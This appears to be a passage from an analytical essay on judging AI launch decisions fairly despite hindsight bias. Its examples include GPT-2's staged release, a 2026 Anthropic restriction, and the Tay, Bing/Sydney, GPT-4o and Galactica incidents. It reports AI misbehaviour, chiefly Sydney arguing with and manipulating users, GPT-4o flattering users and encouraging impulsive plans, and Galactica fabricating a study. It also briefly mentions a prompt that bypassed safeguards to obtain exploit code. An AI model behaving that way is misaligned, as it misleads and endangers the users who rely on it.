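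GPT-2 does offer a rough substitute, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019. If it had been very dangerous, some of the harm should have appeared after that. Jack Clark helped write the February announcement and later moved to the AI company Anthropic. Five years after the announcement, he wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later (Clark, 2024).

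Nine months of warnings may have prepared people for the full model, but they probably didn't help much, because the best detector was still too inaccurate to rely on. Most likely, GPT-2 was not very dangerous and staging its release prevented little harm, but that doesn't settle whether the caution was a mistake.

### Critics who did not wait for the outcome

Some critics had good arguments against OpenAI's decision within days or weeks, when nobody knew how it would turn out.

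The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position that month on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but it objected to how OpenAI had handled the decision. OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing any of them. It had also given journalists access to the full model while refusing it to academics, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could patch fake news, so EFF thought secrecy would only delay learning to live with it.

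In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, estimated what it would cost others to copy GPT-2. He assumed that training it would take 80 graphics processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at about $5,300 a month per server, would cost roughly $50,000, and he doubled this to allow for trial and error. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily find $100,000, but a small research group trying to build defences might not be able to.

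Howard expected a successful copy of GPT-2 to take at least a couple of months, and he thought the extra time was worth having. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

Howard and EFF disagreed about whether a delay could help. EFF thought the risks would only grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. Howard thought people rarely prepare for a threat until they have seen it demonstrated, and that a pause after the demonstration gives them time to prepare. OpenAI later partly met both concerns by giving four universities and institutes access to the larger models before publishing them, though only after lengthy contract negotiations.

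The decision had defenders in 2019 too. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* in The Gradient, in reply to an open letter in the same magazine that urged OpenAI to publish. His main fear was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Near-identical wording had exposed an earlier flood of fake comments to the US telecommunications regulator, and GPT-2 could easily have varied the wording. Zelikman conceded that a copy would probably be online within a few months, and that the corporations and governments with most to gain could build their own. He still thought it worthwhile to practise on a model with limited consequences before a more dangerous one arrived.

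All of these arguments can be checked against facts available in February 2019. A critic who argues only that nothing bad happened relies on something OpenAI could not have known then.

### What a delay has to achieve

The critics' arguments bear on different numbers in the decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose that releasing a model at once carries a 2% chance of a loss of 100 units. Staging the release cuts the chance to 1%, but costs 0.5 units in benefits that people miss while they wait. The expected costs are:

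- immediate release: 0.02 × 100 = 2
- staged release: 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 = 1.5

Staging is the better choice, by 0.5 units. Yet if a developer stages 100 such releases, this is what it can expect:

| What staging does | Releases | What observers see |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to prevent harm | 1 | Harm |
| Prevents harm | 1 | No harm |
| Makes no difference, because no harm was coming | 98 | No harm |

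No harm follows 99 of the 100 releases, and staging prevented harm in only one of those 99. An observer who calls the caution unnecessary after every quiet release will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the developer stops staging as a result, it saves 50 units over 100 releases and loses another 100 to the harm that staging would have prevented.

More generally, staging is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

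where *p* is the chance of harm from an immediate release, *q* is the chance with staging, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of staging. In the example, staging has to cut the chance of harm by more than half a percentage point to be worth its cost.

Howard's estimate concerns the gap between *p* and *q*. If others will soon publish an equivalent model, staging might cut the chance of harm only from 2% to 1.7%. That reduces expected harm by 0.3 units, less than the 0.5 units lost to delay, so the developer should publish at once. EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment concerns *p*. If the true chance of harm is 0.5% and staging halves it, expected harm falls by only 0.25 units. The damage to open research, which also worried EFF, counts toward *c*. Any of these arguments could have defeated the case for delay in February 2019, and none depends on what happened later.

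OpenAI published no estimates of these quantities, so nobody can check its reasoning this way. OpenAI could end a delay at any time but could not undo a release, which counts in its favour but doesn't appear in the formula. A short delay is easier to justify than a long one when a developer knows little about a risk and expects to learn more soon. On that basis, the first few months of delay were reasonable, though the critics were right that OpenAI should have done more to support its claims.

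### OpenAI's later verdict, and Brundage's reply

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, it wrote, safety lessons come from treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as an example. It now expects steady progress, so it prefers to release systems and learn from how people use them, which it calls iterative deployment.

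OpenAI seems to have softened this passage soon after publishing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the passage as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", where the current text reads "outsized". It also quotes OpenAI as writing that it "didn't release" GPT-2, which is now "initially didn't release". Mowshowitz is unlikely to have miscopied "disproportionate", because a reply from the same week also quotes the word. "Disproportionate" implies that the caution was excessive, while "outsized" is a little milder. The added "initially" corrects a mistake, since OpenAI did release GPT-2.

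Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and worked on the GPT-2 release, replied. TechCrunch reported his response in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage asked what evidence there was that the caution had been "disproportionate" given what was known beforehand. He conceded that "Ex post, it prob. would have been OK", but said this did not make it responsible to publish everything with the information available at the time. He also denied that anyone had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps.

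The documents from 2019 mostly support him on that last point. The February announcement gives malicious use as the reason for withholding the model and doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. But OpenAI also wrote that its concerns might grow over time and that it wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study for later decisions. The company may therefore have been more cautious than GPT-2 alone required, but that doesn't make the caution a mistake, because part of it was practice for more powerful models.

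Howard's cost estimate and EFF's objections, both available at the time, partly answer Brundage's question about evidence. In its 2025 passage, OpenAI cites neither and judges the caution against GPT-2's "apparent power" without specifying when that power was assessed. GPT-2 is weak compared with the systems of 2025, but it was among the best text generators in the world when OpenAI had to decide.

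Mowshowitz also defended the 2019 decision. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he wrote, adding that iterative deployment lets a developer test a worrying model while it can still switch the model off. That argument fits a chatbot on the developer's own servers better than it fits GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back the next size but could not switch off the sizes it had already published.

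Brundage worried more about future decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The invented example shows why that would be a bad rule. A 2% chance of harm is far from overwhelming evidence, yet staging the release was still worthwhile.

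### Clark's list of mistakes

Clark's retrospective is more useful than OpenAI's because he sets out what he thinks went wrong. Some of his criticisms would have been fair in 2019. He thinks OpenAI ran too few experiments to justify its list of misuses. He points out that a study supported its claim about fake news, but no experiment supported its claim about impersonation. He also thinks he and his colleagues imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, although few groups had OpenAI's skill and money. In practice, misuse spread once simple interfaces let unskilled people use the models.

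Other parts of his account depend on knowing what came later. He judges that the most disruptive use of language models by 2024 was low-grade content made to earn money online, which was not on OpenAI's list. He also estimates that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 to about $250 in five years, and concludes that nobody can control a technology whose cost drops so quickly. This is a strong argument against trying to keep a model scarce for five years, but a much weaker one against a nine-month delay.

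Clark recalls that the dangers seemed "imminent and significant" to OpenAI. The 2019 announcement was more tentative, describing misuses that OpenAI could imagine. The staff may have been more worried in private than in print, but a reviewer should give more weight to the announcement than to a recollection from five years later.

Clark's most damaging suggestion is that the caution backfired. He suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because some of them wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. In terms of the formula, staging would then have reduced the risk by less than OpenAI hoped, or even increased it. The Brown students' replication fits this suspicion, since they said they wanted to show that replication was feasible. Nvidia's much larger version fits it less well, because a company that makes chips for training AI has its own reasons to train large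 models. Nobody could observe what would have happened without staging, so there is little evidence for either Clark's suspicion or the claim that staging prevented harm.

### Anthropic's restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

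Critics could say that Anthropic reversed itself within two months, because it treated a model of this kind as too risky for the public in April and had one on general sale in June. Anthropic could answer that the public got a model with safeguards, and that it was still restricting the less protected version in June. A restricted release is supposed to lead to something like this, if the developer uses the time to build protections.

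The charge would be fair if Anthropic already had adequate safeguards in April, or if the safeguards it added did not work. Anthropic reports doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the June launch, which suggests that they were not ready in April. Within three days of the launch, there was a dispute over whether they worked.

#### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

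On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

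Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

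The suspension is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic launched Fable 5 carelessly. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that probably no model can resist every such trick, so even a careful developer should expect someone to find one. A better test of the launch decision is how much the trick lets an attacker do, and in Anthropic's tests this one added nothing to what public models could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it because customers could also use the comparison models.

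The government didn't necessarily overreact just because it lifted the controls and no disaster followed. The same reasoning applies to the developer of GPT-2. A fairer criticism is that officials could have asked for the comparison with weaker models before cutting off every foreign user. Running the same prompts on other models takes little effort, and the result could have changed the decision. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The government may have known something that it did not disclose, so outsiders can't yet say whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew at the time.

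The episode also made Fable 5 more cautious. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, and that by 30 June nobody had found a trick that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. The public had used Fable 5 for only three days by then.

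#### What would settle the April decision

None of this shows whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview in April. The Amazon report concerned one narrow way around the safeguards on a different model. To judge the April decision, a reviewer would need to know what Mythos Preview could do without safeguards, and how much that added to the tools attackers already had.

Sceptics could make a strong case that the restriction was needless by showing that cheaper public models find the same vulnerabilities. Every model would have to be given the same task, since finding a flaw in a few suspicious lines of code is much easier than finding it somewhere in a large program. The models would also have to have been available in April, when Anthropic imposed the restriction. If a public model caught up in September, that would show that the restriction was no longer needed, but not that it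 was needless in April.

We can learn even less about Claude Mythos Preview from the lack of a disaster since April than we could about GPT-2 from the lack of one after its release. OpenAI eventually published the full GPT-2, and the years without a disaster that followed were evidence that it had not been very dangerous. In June, Anthropic was still limiting the less protected version of its newer model to vetted partners. If a restricted model causes no harm, that may be because it is harmless or because only trustworthy people can use it.

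### The commercial motive

Sceptics have long suspected that developers call their models dangerous in order to advertise them. Clark recalls that people took the GPT-2 announcement for "weird marketing for a trinket", and Howard reported the same suspicion among academics the day after the announcement. The suspicion was reasonable, because a developer that wants attention has a motive to call its model dangerous whether or not it is. The claim alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. OpenAI had also given journalists access before most researchers, which is consistent with either a publicity campaign or an attempt to warn the public.

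The objection also applies to Anthropic. In explaining its safeguards, the company wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". That may be true and a good reason to restrict the model, but it is also good advertising to buyers of security software.

Caution is stronger evidence of sincere concern when the developer gives up more for it. OpenAI intended to publish GPT-2, not sell it, so it gave up little income by waiting, and its caution is weak evidence. Anthropic gave up more. By its own account, it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, knowing this would frustrate users, and it kept Mythos 5 from most potential customers. It would probably have given up less if the restrictions were purely promotional. But scarcity can increase demand, so even a large sacrifice doesn't prove that the risk was real.

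Commercial motives can also push a developer towards calling its past caution excessive. When OpenAI described its past caution as outsized in 2025, it was losing billions of dollars a year, and TechCrunch pointed out that faster releases could help its finances in the short term. A company in that position benefits if people come to see its early caution as misguided. Clark was at Anthropic when he criticised the GPT-2 decision, and Brundage was defending his own work. All three had a stake in how the decision was judged, which is one more reason to rely on what they wrote in 2019 and on tests that outsiders can repeat.

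### Telling needless caution from caution that worked

A quiet outcome looks the same whether the caution was needless or effective, so reviewers need other evidence, such as what happens when people get the same capability elsewhere. If a rival releases an equivalent model without restrictions and no harm follows, the original caution probably prevented little. If attacks increase, the danger was real, though the restriction may only have postponed it. The copies of GPT-2 provided such a test from August 2019 onwards.

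If a developer's safeguards stop people who were clearly trying to do harm, that is also some evidence that the caution is useful. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for such attempts in its records, but a count of blocked requests would be misleading. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so most blocks may have prevented no harm. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked requests and judge how many came from attackers, and how many of those attackers could have got the same help from another model.

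A delay is also easier to defend if the developer used it for tests that could have changed its plans. In August 2019 OpenAI named two things that might stop the final release: a finding from one of its partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model. It did not specify how bad either would have to be. The Middlebury researchers then found that GPT-2 could generate extremist propaganda, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. That may have been the right choice, but nobody outside the company can tell what result would have stopped it.

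Comparing many releases would be more informative than studying any one of them, but comparing harm rates between restricted and unrestricted models is biased because developers tend to restrict the models that worry them most. Suppose restriction halves the risk of harm, and developers restrict only models that are four times as risky as the rest. The restricted models will then cause harm twice as often as the unrestricted ones, so comparing the two rates will make restriction look harmful. A fair comparison would match models that looked equally dangerous before release, which is possible only if developers record how dangerous they thought each model was.

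## Launches called reckless after they failed

When a launch fails, people usually complain that the developer took too little care, which is the opposite of the complaint about GPT-2. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much such a complaint depends on knowing about the failure. They asked some people to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and others to judge the city's decision not to pay, given that a flood had followed.

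### The drawbridge experiment

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to choose whether to keep an operator on duty through the winter, when ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and dam the river. An operator could raise the bridge and let the ice through. This would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

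In one version, 25 students heard the evidence at a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 heard it at a trial. In the trial version, the city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had blocked the river during the bridge's first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. Both groups heard nearly the same testimony. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years. The judge told the trial participants to estimate the risk from what the city knew when it decided.

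In the planning group, 24% chose to hire the operator, but 57% of the trial participants held the city responsible for not hiring one. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points.

Kamin and Rachlinski also tried to remove the bias. In half of the trials, the judge warned participants about hindsight and asked them to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the participants who received it, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who didn't. Kamin and Rachlinski noted that successful attempts in earlier studies had required people to state reasons something else might have happened, or to list facts supporting other outcomes. Just reminding members of a review panel about hindsight bias therefore probably won't help much.

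Some of the gap could come from jurors reasonably learning from the flood. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that the yearly risk is 5%, and a 30% chance that it is 15%. Her average estimate is 8%, which is below the cutoff, so she would not hire the operator. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely at the higher rate, so seeing one raises her average to about 10.6%, which is above the cutoff. That would justify hiring an operator for the next winter, but the judge had asked her to estimate the risk from what the city knew before the flood.

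Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that some participants may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a probability to match it. In those cases, the flood would have changed their judgment of the city directly, as in outcome bias, and their high estimates would have been justifications added afterwards. Estimates differed by decision in both versions. Participants who found against the city put the risk at 18% on average, close to the 16% among planners who wanted the operator. Those who found for the city and planners who did not want the operator both averaged about 7%.

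The experiment also does not show that the planners were right. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested that people may have a "foresight bias" that makes them underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. AI developers planning a launch could make the same mistake.

### Three grades of foreseeability

A reviewer can reduce the influence of the outcome by asking how the developer could have learned of a flaw before launch. There are three possible answers:

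- *Warned and ignored*: someone told the developer about the flaw, clearly enough for it to act, and it launched without dealing with the problem.
- *Discoverable by an ordinary test*: nobody raised the flaw, but a routine and affordable test would probably have exposed it.
- *Not discoverable at reasonable cost*: finding the flaw would have taken a lucky guess or far more testing than the risk justified.

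In the strict sense, a launch is reckless if the developer knew of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead anyway, but people often use the word for any launch that goes badly. A developer that ignored a warning about something serious may have been reckless, while one that skipped an ordinary test was careless. A developer that could not have found the flaw with reasonable effort was neither reckless nor careless.

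It is tempting to assume that any flaw the public finds in a day must have been easy to find. But the public runs far more tests than a developer can. If a flaw appears in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test conversations is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in one conversation in 10,000, a team that holds 1,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users holding one conversation each will see it about 100 times, possibly on the first day. If the flaw appears in one conversation in 100, the same team is almost certain to find it. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to how often the flaw appears under the conditions a sensible tester would try than to how quickly it reached the newspapers.

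### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. It began producing racial slurs and attacks on feminism, and Microsoft took it offline after less than 24 hours (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

Microsoft had an encouraging precedent in its chatbot XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using, according to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). But XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored web, where, as Fortune (2016) pointed out, local watchdogs would probably have shut down trolls who tried to provoke it. A chatbot that was easy to corrupt could have run there for years without a scandal, so XiaoIce's success was weak evidence that Tay would be safe on Twitter. Microsoft also knew the conditions were different. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote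 the apology, explained that the company had wanted to see how a chatbot like XiaoIce would do in a "radically different cultural environment".

Lee blamed a coordinated attack. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which he did not describe. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay repeated users' phrases when told to "repeat after me" and added them to its vocabulary. If so, a single tester could have found the weakness in a minute by asking Tay to repeat an insult, though coordination would have made the damage worse.

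An ordinary test could therefore probably have revealed Tay's flaw, and Microsoft was careless to miss it. The case for calling the company reckless is weaker, because there is no sign that anyone had warned it about the flaw. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but he wrote his apology two days after the failure, so it is poor evidence of what was foreseeable beforehand.

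### Bing chat

Microsoft had some warning before its Bing chatbot unsettled Kevin Roose in February 2023. It had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had produced the reply "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it resembled what Roose and others later saw. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, found the same arguing and manipulation in the forum thread.

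Another user wrote on the forum that the chatbot should be removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. After Roose's column, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's executive for advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reported that Parakhin later conceded that the analysis behind this claim seemed to have missed some complaints.

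Microsoft told Bloomberg (2023) that Sydney was based on earlier models. That makes the complaints a weaker warning, since a new model might not have had the same fault. But Microsoft still had a good reason to test the new model for it.

*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of the public preview, reported that the chatbot's problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It added that provoking the chatbot took a lot of prompting, so most users would not run into the problems. A tester could have asked 15 hostile questions in less than an hour. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing by saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He was right that some surprises emerge only in public use, and Microsoft wrote that it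 hadn't fully envisioned people using the chat for entertainment. But long conversations were something Microsoft's own staff could have tried before launch.

Later in 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported a more direct warning. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had reportedly warned Microsoft against rushing it into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. A summary republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, adds that OpenAI was mainly concerned about inaccurate or "unhinged" answers. It would be hard to excuse ignoring such a warning from the company that knew the model best. But the report appeared after the failure, when people may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. A dated copy would help settle how clear it was.

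Microsoft took some precautions. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had delayed launching Sydney with GPT-4 while it built a "safety harness". Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that staff had studied the possible harms before launch. Microsoft also limited the preview to some users and could change or switch off the chatbot at any time. On this evidence, Microsoft was careless to launch without catching the problem. Whether it was reckless depends on what OpenAI told it, though the expected harm was in any case mostly some disturbing conversations.

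The charge of recklessness may fit the earlier trial in India better. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release. In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft began testing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the version tested there contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, also describes a release in India without a required safety review. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the same investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test.

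If these accounts are right, Microsoft skipped a safeguard it had agreed to in advance, which was a fault whatever happened next. The India trial led to a few complaints on a forum and caused no scandal for months, so a reviewer who looked only at results would have approved it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

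OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, on 29 April, it explained that it had intended the update to make the model's personality more intuitive, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This admission concerns how OpenAI trained the model, not what it knew when it decided to launch.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers the launch decision in detail. OpenAI's offline evaluations, tests run before a model's public release, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update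 because users seemed to like it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The good A/B results should not have reassured OpenAI much about sycophancy. The tests measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably have scored about as well as a good one, or better. OpenAI could have worked this out beforehand, especially since the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training.

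The testers' doubts are harder to weigh. Looking back, OpenAI thought they had been "hinting at something important". But a vague remark can seem more important once people know what went wrong, just as the British officers' "sharp reverses" seemed more relevant to Fischhoff's readers who believed the British had won. To judge the doubts fairly, we would need to know how often testers say a model feels off when nothing is wrong.

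Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers express vague doubts about 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 4 bad ones and 19 good ones, so only about one in six of the updates they doubted would have a serious problem. Cancelling all 23 would stop the 4 bad ones but lose the 19 good ones. OpenAI could instead spend a few more days finding out what was bothering the testers. In its account, OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it. On these invented figures, a short delay for further testing would have been better than either.

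OpenAI could have discovered the new version's sycophancy with an ordinary test, and it was careless not to run one. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and researchers elsewhere had published tests for it by 2023. A tester could simply have described the same foolish business plan to the old and new versions and compared how much each praised it.

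Recklessness is harder to establish, because the doubts were vague and OpenAI seems not to have recognised the danger. But the size of the audience counts against the company. ChatGPT had 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), and some of them relied on it for personal advice. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it. Lawsuits over GPT-4o have since alleged much more serious harm than flattery, but the April launch has to be judged on what OpenAI could have learned by then.

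OpenAI has promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also plans to test models for sycophancy, which is the more dependable remedy because nobody has to guess which vague doubts matter.

### Galactica and ChatGPT

Two launches in November 2022 show how differently people can judge the same known flaw. Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Both models invented facts. Matsakis recounts that Galactica generated a fake study about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta withdrew Galactica's public demonstration within three days. ChatGPT later set the record for the fastest-growing user base of any app, according to Engadget.

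Both companies knew about the flaw at launch and disclosed it. Meta warned on Galactica's website that language models can make things up, and OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and told people not to rely on it for anything important, Fortune reported. His warning was stronger, but it came after the launch, so it counts for less in judging the launch.

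Some differences known beforehand do favour OpenAI. Meta presented Galactica as a scientific tool that could summarise research and write encyclopedia-style articles. A false reference is a failure at that job, and it is easy to miss in a text that looks like a scientific paper. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview for general conversation. It had also trained the model on human ratings, partly to make it decline harmful requests, and Galactica had no comparable training. Such training might have made Galactica refuse to describe the benefits of eating glass, although users soon found ways around ChatGPT's refusals.

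Meta also published Galactica's weights, so withdrawing the demonstration did not withdraw the model. Publishing the weights therefore deserved at least as much criticism as launching the demonstration. OpenAI kept ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could still have withdrawn the model.

These are fair reasons to judge Galactica's launch somewhat more harshly, but they don't justify calling it reckless and OpenAI's a triumph. If it was reckless to offer the public a language model that invents facts, even with a warning, then OpenAI was reckless too. Meta should instead be criticized for advertising Galactica for work that the model could not do reliably.

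ChatGPT's popularity can't settle whether OpenAI took enough care. It is good evidence that people wanted ChatGPT, but little evidence that OpenAI had good grounds to expect them to use it safely. The magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* describes Altman as having "zero regrets" about the release, which he considered a public service. But if the fake study about crushed glass had come from ChatGPT in its first week and someone had acted on it, many people would have called the launch irresponsible, even though OpenAI's information on 30 November would have been the same.

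### Google's LaMDA

Google announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer it to the general public. In 2022 it let small groups try a restricted version. This could seem prudent until ChatGPT succeeded, after which many people thought Google had been timid and had wasted its lead.

Google executives told staff in December 2022 that wrong answers could damage the company more than they would a start-up. They had a motive to say so once a rival had overtaken them, but they could have made the same argument before ChatGPT's launch. People already relied on Google for accurate search results, and a small company had less trust to lose.

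An invented example shows how two companies with equally good models could both be right to choose differently. Suppose that releasing a chatbot would bring either company a benefit of 20 units, with a 30% chance of an embarrassing failure. The failure would cost a start-up 10 units and Google 100. The expected values are:

- start-up: 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 17
- Google: 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −10

The start-up should release its chatbot and Google should wait. Suppose ChatGPT's release then shows that people want chatbots far more than anyone expected, and the benefit to Google is really 60 units. Google's expected value becomes 60 − 30 = 30, so it should launch. ChatGPT's success would be a good reason for Google to change its policy, but it would not show that the earlier policy was a mistake.

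Google seems to have had a lot at stake. In February 2023 an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The loss is weak evidence that Google had been right to wait, because it was only one outcome and investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's progress.

A stronger criticism is that Google could have measured demand sooner. A small public trial in 2021 would have cost little and might have changed the company's estimate of the benefit. Critics could also object that Google was protecting its reputation rather than the public. Neither criticism depends on how ChatGPT was received. Given what Google knew before November 2022, keeping LaMDA from general release was defensible, and calling that decision timid relies mostly on ChatGPT's reception.

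### Whether hindsight bias gives careless firms an excuse

Critics of AI companies could object that concern about hindsight bias helps the companies most. Almost any failure looks uncertain beforehand, and a company can always accuse its critics of judging with hindsight. The worry is realistic, because some legal scholars have proposed correcting for the bias by lowering the standard of care, and the most extreme proposal would give immunity to people who cause harm.

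Parakhin's claim about "zero negative feedback" shows how easily someone can make this excuse without intending to deceive. He had to correct it because the complaints were on a public forum. Microsoft has since taken that forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives, as Willison notes. If users in India had complained by private email, outsiders might still believe that nobody had reported the problem. A company's claim that a failure was unforeseeable deserves little weight if the company won't release its records.

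The drawbridge experiment is also a limited defense for developers. The planners who declined to hire an operator had listened to half an hour of evidence, including an engineer's memorandum about the danger, and they knew what the operator would cost and how large the loss could be. Kamin and Rachlinski worried that a city which had weighed the risk this carefully could still lose in court. A developer that never looked for a flaw didn't weigh the risk, so it can't claim that hindsight has made a careful decision look bad.

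Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that companies facing biased juries would spend too much on precautions. This prediction assumes that the companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. If most careless launches go unnoticed or unpunished, developers may spend too little on testing, even if people judge the few launches that become scandals too harshly. Excusing the careless launches that do come to light would further weaken developers' incentive to test.

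According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, outcome bias leads people to assume that anyone who causes an accident has been careless. But people who criticize a failed launch aren't necessarily biased. Their criticisms may well have occurred to them only after the scandal, but before launch Microsoft could have asked Tay to repeat an insult, and OpenAI could have tested its update for flattery.

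## Company accounts that name a single cause

After an incident, the developer usually gives the first detailed explanation, because it has the records. The developer often names one root cause, such as an employee, a setting or a piece of old code. That choice affects how people judge the company, because a reviewer who accepts that an employee broke the rules may never ask why one person could do so much damage.

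### Why one cause stands out afterwards

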